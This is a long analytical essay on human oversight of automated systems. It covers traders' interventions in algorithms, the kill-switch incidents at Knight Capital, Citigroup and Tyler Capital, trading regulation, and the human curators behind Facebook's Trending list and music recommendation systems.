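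Beverungen and Lange, in *Cognition in High-frequency Trading*, also see limits to full automation, which they attribute to competition and to the necessary "stupidity" of the algorithms. This is plausible because an algorithm that has to act within microseconds has little time to check whether something odd is happening, so the firm needs a person to do it.

The two ethnographies conflict less than they seem to. Seyfert's traders intervened because the market had changed, while the norm that Borch and Lange describe discourages interventions prompted by a change in the trader's mood. Even a trader who follows the norm strictly could widen his spreads during a takeover rumour. Seyfert also noticed that people in the industry talk about automation as if it removed human beings, even though many people still work at their own trading desks.

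His evidence also has limits. He never counts the interventions, so "regular" could mean ten times a day or once a week. Firms controlled what he saw, and he could not publish details of how they arranged their equipment. He also argues that traders and algorithms form an "affective symbiosis", in which bonds of sight and sound partly dissolve the trader's separate self, but his observations about the shifts and the sirens don't depend on that theory.

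### Responsibility without placing the trades

Most of the traders in these two studies choose strategies, set parameters and switch things off, so they don't fit the caretaker role. They still call themselves traders, although an algorithm places most of the trades. They feel attached to their algorithms and responsible for what the algorithms do, so they need discipline not to intervene.

The attachment is often unpleasant, and traders who saw themselves only as the machine's caretakers would probably worry less. Seyfert quotes a trader, Michael Halls-Moore, who says that one always worries about what the model has left out, and that living through a losing period is "never fun". A former trader said that a losing trade is twice as draining as a winning trade is rewarding, even when the machine does the trading.

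The ethnographer Marc Lenglet came closer to the caretaker claim because he found that working through algorithms weakened traders' sense of responsibility. The difference may depend on whose trades they are. Lenglet studied algorithms that carry out orders, and a broker who uses one for a client may have chosen neither the trade nor the code. Most of Seyfert's interviewees worked at firms with five to a hundred employees that traded their own money. People in these two positions are unlikely to feel equally responsible. The caretaker description probably fits best where one person chooses the trade, another writes the algorithm and a third watches it run.

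That division of labour can also leave the person at the screen with little basis for an override. Some brokers that could not keep up with the largest firms began using those firms' algorithms. One executive whom Beunza and colleagues interviewed had asked a fund's head of trading about slippage, the difference between the expected and actual cost of a trade. She said it was zero, then guessed a very small number and asked whether that was reasonable. This is one unflattering anecdote about another firm, but the researchers also worried that non-experts were using algorithms without the practical knowledge behind them.

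Trading firms also restrict knowledge deliberately. Lange did fieldwork at five of them, in stays of a few hours to six weeks, and collected 82 interviews with traders, compliance officers, lawyers and others. The firms feared imitation, since a trading idea may fit into two sentences and someone can copy the code in minutes. Traders who had left the firm Citadel used what they knew of its algorithms to make them place losing trades. Staff therefore treated knowing as little as possible about the strategies as a way to manage risk, and Lange found that firms also kept strategies secret inside their own trading rooms.

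Seyfert doesn't think a trader needs to have read the code, as long as he knows how the algorithm should behave and which market conditions it suits. That seems right for routine adjustments, but less convincing when the algorithm behaves in a way nobody expected. ScienceNordic reports that managers can lose track of which algorithms their competing teams have built, and that the algorithms sometimes trade against each other, which can be illegal as well as expensive. Min and Borch (2021), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, describe automated markets as full of complex interactions and tightly coupled. Tight coupling means that one failure quickly leads to the next, so there may be no time to find the person who knows the code.

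According to Limn, the former technology chief of a large high-speed trading firm told Lange that he occasionally shut down trading machines to see how people handled the breakdown. Culley's 2024 thesis on conduct risk finds that compliance officers, risk analysts and developers are now also essential to deploying algorithms, while senior managers usually sit several layers above them. Deciding to stop an algorithm may therefore require knowledge that is spread across several people.

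### Rules that nobody wrote

Leaving an algorithm alone makes most sense if somebody has thought its rules through. Since the mid-2010s, a growing number of firms have supplemented or replaced their hand-written rules with machine learning. People still design the learning system and select and clean the data, but the system determines what to buy and sell, when, and in what quantity.

Borch (2022), in *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading*, compared the two approaches using 213 interviews with people involved in automated trading. He found that people lack insight into how and why some forms of machine learning produce their trading rules. These systems also change the risks that come from not knowing enough, especially when markets change dramatically.

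The person who wrote the rule that buys when demand suddenly rises knew that rising demand tends to push up the price. If a false rumour is behind the demand, the trader can see that this reasoning no longer holds and switch the rule off before it loses much. A learned rule may rely on the same pattern, or on some combination of hundreds of price movements that nobody has a name for. The trader sees its orders and its profits or losses. He can tell that the market looks strange, but he may not know whether that matters to this particular model.

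Learned rules weaken the case for leaving the algorithm alone. A trader who held back from overruling a written rule was deferring to a judgement that he or a colleague had made in a calm moment. With a learned rule he mostly defers to its past results, and it can take months of results to see that a strategy has stopped working. But he also has less basis for deciding when to intervene. Bainbridge had warned that operators can't check a computer's decisions as they happen, but in the plants she wrote about, the designers at least knew the rules.

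Hansen and Borch (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*, after interviewing 182 people in finance, 45 of whom were applying machine learning themselves. Firms use machine-learning models to turn uncertainty about the market into risks they can manage, but the models introduce a new and deeper uncertainty.

One response is to limit how much the model can invest. Limits work even if nobody understands the model, but they are harder to set, because a firm that can't tell why a model trades as it does can't easily predict which limits it will need. Overrides also become cruder. A trader can change the spread in a written rule and know roughly what will happen, but with a neural network he can mostly just reduce its limits or turn it off.

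Another response is to try to explain the model. Borch and Min's *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* examines how people at a trading firm tried to make sense of their neural network's predictions. An explanation would help a good deal if the trader could tell from it when to distrust the model, but in the medical experiments, showing people an AI's reasons sometimes made them trust a wrong answer more.

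Some practitioners think the worry is exaggerated. *Robo traders not so different from us, says Man AHL risk chief*, in the trade magazine Risk.net, presents the view of a risk manager at an investment firm that has long used such algorithms. He considers supervising them similar to supervising human portfolio managers, and says one just has to get to know them. He is right that a firm can't see inside its human traders either, and controls them largely by setting limits and watching results. But a manager can ask a human trader why he has bought so much of one share. Supervision of human traders is also not a high standard. Nick Leeson speculated for years without the approval of his employer, Barings, and the bank learned the extent of his losses only when they destroyed it in 1995.

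The opacity hasn't gone away since those interviews. Borch's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026) describes "trading automatons" that learn from markets, act semi-independently, and are becoming harder to understand even for their designers. The book draws on over a decade of fieldwork, according to the University of Copenhagen's notice, so it is better evidence of a long trend than of what firms did this year.

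There is very little reliable public evidence about the newer AI agents at trading firms, or about who may overrule them, because the firms are secretive and fieldwork takes years to appear in print. How much authority traders keep will depend largely on which decisions the agents get. An agent that only collects news doesn't change the trader's authority. One that adjusts parameters or decides when to stop a strategy takes over decisions that earlier automation left to people. A trader supervising it would be much closer to a caretaker than the people studied by Seyfert and by Borch and Lange.

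## Stopping a trading system: Knight Capital, Citigroup and Tyler Capital

A person may be able to stop an algorithm from making more trades, but cannot take back the ones it has already made. Most algorithmic trading firms have a kill switch, a control that halts a system at once and cancels all outstanding orders. Firms also set limits that catch bad orders before they are sent. Some limits are hard blocks, which an individual trader cannot override, and others are soft blocks, which are warnings the trader can dismiss. Knight Capital, Citigroup and Tyler Capital each had to stop a trading system quickly, and how well they did depended on who could see the problem, who could act and how long they took.

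### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order system ran out of control for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. It is a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

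Knight's router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg would still stop. In July 2012 it installed new code, which reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody did.

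When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders with that flag reached the eighth server. Power Peg started up and, without its counter, kept sending orders long after the customers had their shares. The result was about 4 million trades in 154 stocks:

4,000,000 trades ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ 1,500 trades a second

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10 million a minute

At that average rate, a five-minute discussion about whether to disconnect would have cost about $50 million, though the actual loss also depended on what Knight got for the shares afterwards.

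Knight could have caught the problem before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails about a router error, with the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

Senior staff saw large positions building up at the open. The unwanted shares went into an account that held several kinds of trades, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. Knight's main risk monitor raised no alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to memorize them. The monitor also fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning.

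Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account, but nothing enforced it automatically. After 45 minutes, Knight had about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others. The $6.65 billion total grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have stopped the orders after roughly one second.

Knight relied on its technology team to find the fault while the router was still trading, and had given staff no guidance on when to disconnect it. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is usually a sensible response to a software fault, and the mistake would have been harmless if the team had disconnected the router first.

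The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, which was small next to the trading loss. A competitor soon took Knight over.

### Citigroup

At Citigroup's London broker, a person made the mistake and software stopped most of it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge on the morning of 2 May 2022. One of the tools for building baskets of shares was down, so the trader typed the order in directly and entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the dollar amount. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

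The trader did check the total. The field they looked at should have shown the 58 million units multiplied by the index price of about $7,684. But the price feed was also down, and the system used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" rather than "Cancel all", the only other option. The trader then clicked OK on a final box showing that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader wanted to sell.

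This is what happened to the basket (the values are rounded):

| | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading algorithm's system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order. Citigroup still lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

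Traders at Citigroup had good reason to think that the warnings meant little. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes an incident on the same desk in November 2020, when a trader closed a warning that turned out to matter. The trader explained that problems with market data often triggered that pop-up. As in the complacency experiments, traders had learned that it was usually safe to ignore the warnings. Citigroup's own reviewers reported twice in 2020 that managers in its share-trading business were not monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks.

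A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, but nobody had installed it in London. Another control suspended trading in any share whose price moved too far. Staff had loosened its limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years.

Within eleven days of the incident, London had a hard block on baskets above $4 billion, the same level as in New York. That is nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so the block will stop absurdly large orders but let very large ones through. A lower limit would catch more mistakes but also stop more genuine trades, which the trader could not then push through alone.

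Citigroup also had people monitoring the algorithm, but the desk that normally did this was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and passed none on. Its staff were telephoning other trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

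The trader found the mistake at 09:07, on a screen showing the desk's overall risk. They had expected about positive $1.1 billion but saw negative $800 million, and the negative figure was growing quickly. After several attempts, they cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

The regulators' counts differ in places. The FCA says hard blocks stopped 58 orders, while the Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 hard-block alerts, probably because one counted orders and the other counted alerts. There were two hard blocks, one on an order's value and one on its number of shares, so seven orders that exceeded both limits would account for the difference.

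The FCA also says the second team's software filtered out all but eight "information alerts", which is confusing because there were 284 of those and the FCA says the team missed 226 suspensions. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) counts 234 suspension alerts in its summary, of which the filter removed 226 and let eight through. The PRA says the trader cancelled about 15 minutes after the order, while the FCA's timings make it about 14.

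### Tyler Capital

Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people, used its kill switch on a system that was working normally. The firm trades its own money, mostly in futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and since 2014 all its strategies have come from machine learning. Min and Borch visited the firm three times, interviewed 18 of its people and read its internal incident reports.

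The trading system ran on a server next to the exchange's computers in Illinois, and staff in London watched it through a network with two transatlantic cables. In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both cables, although the network company had placed them far apart to prevent a single accident from doing so.

The server in Illinois went on trading, but staff in London could no longer closely follow its orders. An automatic alert reported the lost connection, and the head of trading began a procedure that the firm had written in advance. He worked with the firm's engineers, the network company and the exchange to find the cause, and switched on the CME's slower monitoring tool. He decided that the tool wasn't good enough and used the kill switch, less than 30 minutes after the firm learned of the problem. The network came back about twelve hours later, and staff then checked every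 order and reviewed how they had handled the incident.

Min and Borch note that firms routinely press the kill switch when they are losing too much money, whereas Tyler did so when it had only lost sight of what its system was doing. Stopping whenever the system can't be seen is a good rule for an algorithm that nobody fully understands. Traders can easily tell that a screen has gone dark, even though they often can't tell whether a learned strategy has stopped working. The rule should also suit traders who train themselves not to intervene, because following it doesn't depend on fear or excitement.

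In the autumn of 2018, Tyler hired a large American law firm to help it rehearse for a disaster. Tyler's staff invented a scenario in which the system's strategies interacted to build up huge positions and set off a market panic while the monitoring was faulty. They had to loosen some of the system's controls to make this possible. The lawyers then held a mock litigation and questioned Tyler as a regulator would. The lawyers, whom Tyler was paying, concluded that its protections were "extremely strong", but Tyler still tightened some of its monitoring procedures afterwards.

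Min and Borch concede that their account may seem too favorable. Tyler let them use its name, perhaps because it hoped to set a standard for the industry, and people at any trading firm have an interest in seeming reliable. The researchers checked what they heard against documents and other interviews and were convinced that the commitment was genuine. They think Tyler had probably gone further than most firms, so it is better evidence of what a firm can do than of common practice.

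Min and Borch also point out that almost 30 minutes is slow. At Knight's average rate of loss, a delay that long would have cost about $300 million. Knight took 45 minutes to react to a fault in the trading itself, although Min and Borch plausibly expect that most firms would react to such a fault much faster.

### Where the time went

| | Knight | Citigroup | Tyler |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 8:01, 89 minutes before the open | 08:56, before any order reached the market | Automatic alert after the cables broke |
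| Somebody noticed | Around the open at 9:30 | 09:07 | On the alert |
| Trading stopped | About 10:15 | 09:10:30 | Within 30 minutes of the alert |
| Main cause of delay | Looking for the fault | Not noticing | Deciding whether to stop |

Knight's senior staff noticed the positions early and presumably had the authority to disconnect the router, but they had no rule for when to do so. Without one, they tried to diagnose the runaway orders, though a person can stop a system without knowing why it is misbehaving. At Citigroup, the trader took more than ten minutes to notice the mistake but less than four, including failed attempts, to cancel the order.

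Tyler had a written procedure and a named person in charge, which probably explains much of why it did better. Its decision was also easier because it traded only its own money, so stopping cost it some profit but inconvenienced no clients. A broker that disconnects during trading hours turns its customers away, and an employee who disconnects over a false alarm may have to justify it. The SEC did not report whether such worries delayed anyone at Knight.

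### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Sociologists and organisation researchers have long argued over whether good management can prevent disasters in complicated technical systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents will happen sooner or later, whatever the managers do, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of such systems interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily see, and the tight coupling leaves people little time to step in. Perrow also argued that safety devices can make accidents more likely by adding complexity.

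Other researchers studied high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. The researchers attribute this record to staff who look for small failures and report them, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations and prepare to recover from surprises. In an emergency, the person who knows most takes charge, whatever their rank.

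Min and Borch apply both theories to trading. Tyler fits the second well. It treated a lost connection as a serious failure even though no trade had gone wrong, and looked for lessons afterwards. In October 2011, Knight had lost almost $7.5 million because one desk kept using test data when real trading began. In contrast to Tyler, Knight fixed that particular problem but did not broadly consider how else bad orders might get out.

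The SEC thought a simple double-check of the new code could have prevented Knight's disaster, which suggests bad management rather than an inevitable accident. But it is easier to see afterwards which check mattered. The old function, the moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server were each harmless alone, so Knight would have had to guess which of many possible checks was the important one. Perrow's theory also explains the failed repair well, since the team could not see that only the new code kept Power Peg switched off on the other servers.

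An earlier incident at Citigroup supports Perrow's warning about safety devices. In January 2021, the firm's share-trading business asked its engineers to switch off a risk check that duplicated another one. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the check for repeated orders. In May, the system began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single share. Citigroup's monitoring staff did not notice, because they were relying on alerts from the disabled check. The exchange discovered the problem at 14:27, and a Citigroup IT team, after asking a trading desk for approval, cancelled the order by hand by 14:45. By then the system had generated 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second that takes about half an hour, so the system had probably been sending them for some 12 minutes before anyone noticed.

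*From latent risk to market collapse* (Haynes, 2026) applies another idea from safety engineering, the Swiss Cheese Model, to market crashes. In this model, each layer of defence has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The model fits Citigroup's basket better than Knight's router. The basket passed through gaps in several layers, but other layers caught most of it. Knight had controls on orders before they reached the router, but few on the orders it sent out.

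### When everybody stops at once

Min and Borch mainly criticise both theories for treating each organisation in isolation. Trading firms react to each other within microseconds, so a firm that prudently stops trading can harm the rest. The best-known example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when a few shares traded for one cent and US share and futures prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly.

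In the official account, a mutual fund was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth $4.1 billion. High-speed algorithms predicted from this selling that prices would fall further, and sold as well. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected that the fund's contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% while the fund was selling. CME had an interest in showing that its market worked, but its figures are a fair reason not to blame the fund alone. However, most of the largest traders were both buying and selling, and a smaller trader who only sells can still push the price down.

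Precautions at other firms then probably made the fall worse. Many trading firms buy fast price data directly from each exchange and check it against a slower public feed. If the two disagree, the algorithm may be trading on wrong prices, so it stops. That afternoon, the New York Stock Exchange's data reached the public feed more than 20 seconds late on average for several stocks. Many algorithms paused as designed, which left fewer buyers in a falling market. The regulators concluded in their final report that these pauses did not play a dominant role, but later researchers have argued that they were critical.

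Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level, can set off a chain reaction. Suppose a share trades at $100, three firms have stop-loss orders at $98, $96 and $94, and each firm's sale lowers the price by $2. If the price falls to $98 for some unrelated reason, the first firm's sale lowers it to $96, which triggers the second sale and then the third, and the price ends at $92. Each firm has sensibly limited its own loss, but together they have turned a $2 fall into an $8 one. Nobody could foresee this because stop-loss orders stay hidden until they are triggered.

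A pause for the whole futures market seems to have worked much better. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the US futures regulator, the CFTC, reports that the CME's system automatically stopped trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds at 2:45 p.m. Prices rebounded afterwards. The timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the rebound, but it plausibly could have, because a market-wide pause stops sellers too and gives buyers time to return. When only one firm stops, it takes its buying out of the market while others go on selling. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares, but orders could go to other exchanges, and the staffs could not yet tell whether the slowdown had helped or hurt.

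A kill switch therefore protects the firm that presses it but may pass some of the risk to everyone else. Tyler, a medium-sized firm, probably did no harm by withdrawing for a day, but the effect might have been serious if every firm with a broken cable had done the same during a crash. Min and Borch suggest that regulators could require market makers, the firms that exchanges reward for always offering to buy and sell, to stay in the market for longer. At the London Stock Exchange, market makers in derivatives have to be present for only half of a normal trading day. Min and Borch admit, however, that such a duty would conflict with a firm's need to use its kill switch. An operator with a few seconds to decide can't be expected to work out the effect on the whole market, so the exchanges have to provide market-wide pauses.

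### What the rules require

The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent what happened at Knight. Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders beyond pre-set credit or capital limits. Brokers must also document these controls and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify compliance every year. The certificate Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 mentioned only "processes" to comply with the rule, because of a drafting error he did not notice.

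Monitoring alone does not satisfy this rule. Knight's risk monitor displayed trades after they had happened, so even someone watching it closely could not have used it to prevent an order. The SEC also interpreted the broker's general duty to control its risks as including clear guidance for technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

MiFID II, the European Union's main law on trading, took effect in 2018 and requires algorithmic trading firms to have suitable risk controls, limits on trading, tested systems and proper monitoring. Min and Borch worry that words like "suitable" are so open to interpretation that a firm could formally comply without making the market much safer.

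*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which also applies in the UK, is more specific. Article 12 requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. That information could have helped Knight's staff when they were trying to work out where their positions came from.

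The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2017) was asked whether a firm needs a single button that cancels all its orders. It answered that the firm must be able to cancel any or all of them immediately, and called this ability essential, particularly when an algorithm is not behaving as expected. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* also requires exchanges to have a kill switch, so that they can cancel a member's orders if, for example, the member asks because a technical problem prevents it from cancelling them itself.

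A kill switch that meets Article 12 cancels only orders that have not yet become trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have held all the shares it had bought by then. Article 12 also doesn't specify who should press the switch or on what evidence. It ensures that a firm can stop trading, but Knight's staff mainly lacked a reason to stop that they could act on quickly.

Recent reviews suggest that more firms have controls than have made clear who is responsible for them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, but some had not clearly defined who owned those controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. Some firms' lists of algorithms did not name the people allowed to operate them,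 a basic omission if an algorithm has to be stopped quickly. The FCA later disclosed, in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had required formal assurances of progress from two of the firms.

The FCA worked from the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, further data and meetings. It published no figures on how long the firms' staff would take to notice and stop a runaway algorithm, though that delay mattered most at Knight and Citigroup.

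ESMA and national regulators reviewed the same kind of controls across the EU in 2024 to follow up on the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, where Citigroup was selling part of its basket. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such controls but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement from supervisors.

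ESMA also says that if an algorithm has chosen an order's price, timing or quantity, the rules on algorithmic trading apply even when a trader approves each order before it goes out. A firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent. But the FCA found that some firms did not have a good technical understanding of how their third-party algorithms were developed. Their staff might therefore struggle to tell when to suspend one.

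## Editors and recommendation engineers on content platforms

A trading firm can judge its algorithm by how much money it made that day. A platform that ranks news stories or songs has no equally plain measure of success, because people disagree about which stories matter and which songs are good, so somebody has to decide what the software should optimize for. Whoever decides this may have a great deal of power even if they no longer pick any stories or songs, while a colleague who checks the same system's output may have very little.

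### Facebook's Trending desk

In January 2014, Facebook added Trending, a short list of popular news topics, to the top right-hand corner of its site. The list was separate from the News Feed, the main stream of posts. An algorithm looked for subjects with many mentions and a sudden rise in mentions, and a small team in New York reviewed the results. Gizmodo's *Want to Know What Facebook Really Thinks of Journalists?* describes the team as a dozen or so young journalists who worked in a basement on contracts with outside firms.

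These curators read down a list of topics the algorithm had ranked by popularity. They worked out which news event each was about, wrote a headline and a three-sentence summary, and chose a picture or video and an article to go with it. They could also remove a topic, and did so every day, and one told Gizmodo, "We choose what's trending."

In *Information About Trending Topics*, Osofsky, Facebook's head of global operations, gave the company's account of the same work. Osofsky wrote that at least three outlets from a list of more than a thousand had to corroborate each summary. If most or all of ten major outlets were covering a story, the curators gave it an importance level that could put it in front of more users. They rejected about 40% of the topics in the queue, mainly as noise, such as "DVD" or "#sale", which many people happened to be using for unrelated reasons.

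In the complacency experiments, people stopped checking a program that was usually right. A curator who has to reject two suggestions in five has good reason to keep checking. But a bad suggestion like "#sale" is easy to reject, and rejecting it is poor practice for spotting a false story about a real person.

The curators had a lot of say over the list but didn't feel powerful. Managers timed them and expected about 20 posts a day, or one every 24 minutes in an eight-hour day. Gizmodo interviewed five former curators, and almost all had come to believe they were there to train the algorithm. "We were truly slaves to the algorithm," one said. These accounts are anonymous and come from people who had left, some perhaps with a grievance. Still, the curators seem to have had both real influence and good reason to feel they lacked power, because they decided which topics appeared while other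 people controlled the algorithm and the pace of the work. High-frequency traders, by contrast, felt attached to algorithms whose strategies they had often chosen themselves.

### The bias controversy and the false story

In May 2016, Gizmodo reported claims by former curators that the team had routinely kept conservative topics off the trending list. Republican senator John Thune demanded an explanation. Facebook investigated itself and found no evidence of political bias, but it stopped using the list of ten outlets and promised clearer guidelines and more training, according to Reuters' *Facebook Says No Evidence of Political Bias In 'Trending Topics'* (2016). A company's investigation of itself is weak evidence, but the five curators in Gizmodo's earlier article had seen no sign of colleagues misusing their power to remove topics, and other former staff disputed the charge.

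The row drew attention to Facebook's description of the work, in which Osofsky stressed that eligible topics were "surfaced by our algorithms, not people". NPR's *Amid allegations of bias, Facebook explains how 'Trending Topics' works* (2016) carried a blunter description, in which a team of people was "largely responsible for the overall mix". Both are accurate, since the algorithm proposed topics and people chose among them, but Osofsky's wording makes the people's role easy to overlook.

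Facebook also gave two of the curators' tools new names that make editorial decisions sound like maintenance. "Blacklist" became "revisit", and "injection", which meant replacing a badly labelled topic with a better one, became "topic correction". The company said it wanted clearer terms, and "revisit" was partly justified, because a rejected topic that was still popular came back for a second review, usually after 24 hours.

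On 26 August 2016, Facebook automated much more of Trending. Lichterman (2016) reported that it laid off 26 contract editors and curators and left a team of engineers to oversee the algorithm. In *Search FYI*, Facebook explained that users would now see only a topic's name and the number of people discussing it. Software would choose the news story and take an excerpt from it. Facebook said it couldn't offer Trending to many more people if staff had to summarise every topic by hand. It also saw an advantage in having the team make "fewer individual decisions about topics".

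That weekend, Megyn Kelly, a host on Fox News, appeared in Trending with a headline that called her a traitor and falsely claimed that the channel had thrown her out for backing Hillary Clinton. Gadgets 360's *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News*, reprinted from the Washington Post, traced the article through two other websites to a three-paragraph post whose only news source was a magazine article about Kelly's future at the channel. The story was Facebook's top item about her for several hours, until Monday morning.

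The old procedure would probably have stopped the false article, because a curator would have chosen which article to use and needed three outlets to back up the summary. The new procedure still required staff to confirm that a topic was tied to a real event. Kelly was in the news, so a reviewer who checked only that could have approved the topic and left the software to attach a false article to it.

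Facebook apologised, and Osofsky said it was working to detect hoaxes faster, according to The Washington Times (2016). Fortune (2016) reported that The Washington Post then recorded the trending stories every hour and found more false ones, including a story from a site that promoted a hoax about the September 11 attacks. Without a similar record from the journalists' time, it is hard to say how much worse the list had become.

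### Where the decisions went

| Decision | Under the journalists | After 26 August 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| What the headline and summary should say | Curators wrote both | Disappeared |
| Whether three outlets support the summary | Curators checked | Disappeared with the summaries |
| Whether ten major outlets make a story important | Curators checked until May 2016 | Already gone |
| Which article to feature | Curators chose | Moved into code |
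| Whether a topic is a real news event | Curators confirmed | Remained as a check |
| Whether a topic is only noise | Curators rejected it | Remained as a check |
| How sudden a rise counts as a trend | Already in code | Still in code |

When a decision moves into code, somebody has to make it in advance for every case. Social Media Collective's *Facebook Trending* (2016) gives an example. On the night of a primary election, the trend might be the Republican nomination, the Indiana primary, Trump's win in Indiana, or another politician's response to that win. Software can group the posts at any of these levels, so an engineer has to choose a threshold, which will also apply to tax reform and pop singers. Earlier in 2016, about six engineers wrote and updated the trending algorithm, according to Gizmodo.

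The engineers who took over the checking could in principle do more about a bad result than the journalists, because they could change the rule that had produced it instead of just removing one topic. But Facebook had dismissed the journalists, who had more practice at judging whether a news story was true, and this made the authority to override harder to use.

By January 2017, Facebook was also using reports from users to keep hoaxes out of Trending. Facebook's *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* (2017) answers the question "Do people select topics?" with "No", then explains that a team reviewed the topics to make sure they represented real events. But the team did help select topics, because it could keep them off the list.

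In June 2018 Facebook announced that it was closing Trending. Hardiman (2018) reported in *Removing Trending From Facebook* that the feature was available in only five countries and supplied, on average, under 1.5% of news publishers' clicks. Automation had therefore not brought the growth that Facebook had given as its main reason for automating. Hardiman said that people had found the feature less and less useful and increasingly got their news on phones and through video, so automation may not have caused the closure.

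### Gardeners and park rangers

The Washington Post's reporter called the engineers who replaced the curators the algorithm's "janitors", and people who build recommendation systems also describe their own work in metaphors of upkeep. The anthropologist Nick Seaver studied them in the early 2010s for his book *Computing Taste* (2022). He interviewed people across the American music recommendation industry, went to their conferences and hackathons, and interned at a company he calls Whisper.

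*Parks and Recommendation* (Seaver, 2015) contains an early version of his argument. In 2012, Tim Quirk, then the head of Google Music, told an industry conference that people like him were "park rangers". Record-shop clerks and disc jockeys used to tell people what was great, but a ranger only maintains the paths so that visitors can choose their own way. Quirk added that visitors "might not feel our hand on their backs", but that it was there. A woman whose job was to assess algorithms' output described herself to Seaver as a "data gardener".

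Seaver disagrees with the many critics who think that people disown responsibility by using such images, which make the result look like something that simply grew. He told Jerzak (2023) that a garden isn't natural, since it combines nature with culture and technology. The man who designs Spotify's system of genres knows that he can change it and that some of his choices are arbitrary, but also that he can't make the listening data support whatever result he likes. In Seaver's experience, the people who do this work constantly face confusing surprises from outside their control.

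Seaver reads these images as a way for workers to acknowledge their influence while allowing that what they tend can grow in ways they did not plan. He told Gillespie (2024) that the images express "a kind of bounded control". He also said that engineers talk this way among themselves. That makes it less likely that the images are mainly public relations, though Quirk was speaking in public.

Seaver's book also offers a less gentle image of tending, comparing the makers of recommendation systems to reindeer herders, who want to keep their animals around and increase their number (Pleasants, 2024, *The Humans and Algorithms of Music Recommendation*). Herders care for their animals but also control where they can go. The developers Seaver studied spoke of caring for listeners, and also of getting them "hooked".

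The engineers' daily maintenance work also requires judgement. There is no objective measure of whether two songs are similar, so a developer types in a song he knows, listens to what the system returns, and adjusts the system if the result sounds wrong. When Seaver did some of this scoring himself, he could easily tell that an orchestral recording was nothing like a classic rock song, but he did not know regional styles of rap well enough to judge whether two tracks belonged together. Developers who test a system on music they know build their own sense of what sounds similar into it, usually without anyone deciding that they should.

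### Playlist curators at streaming services

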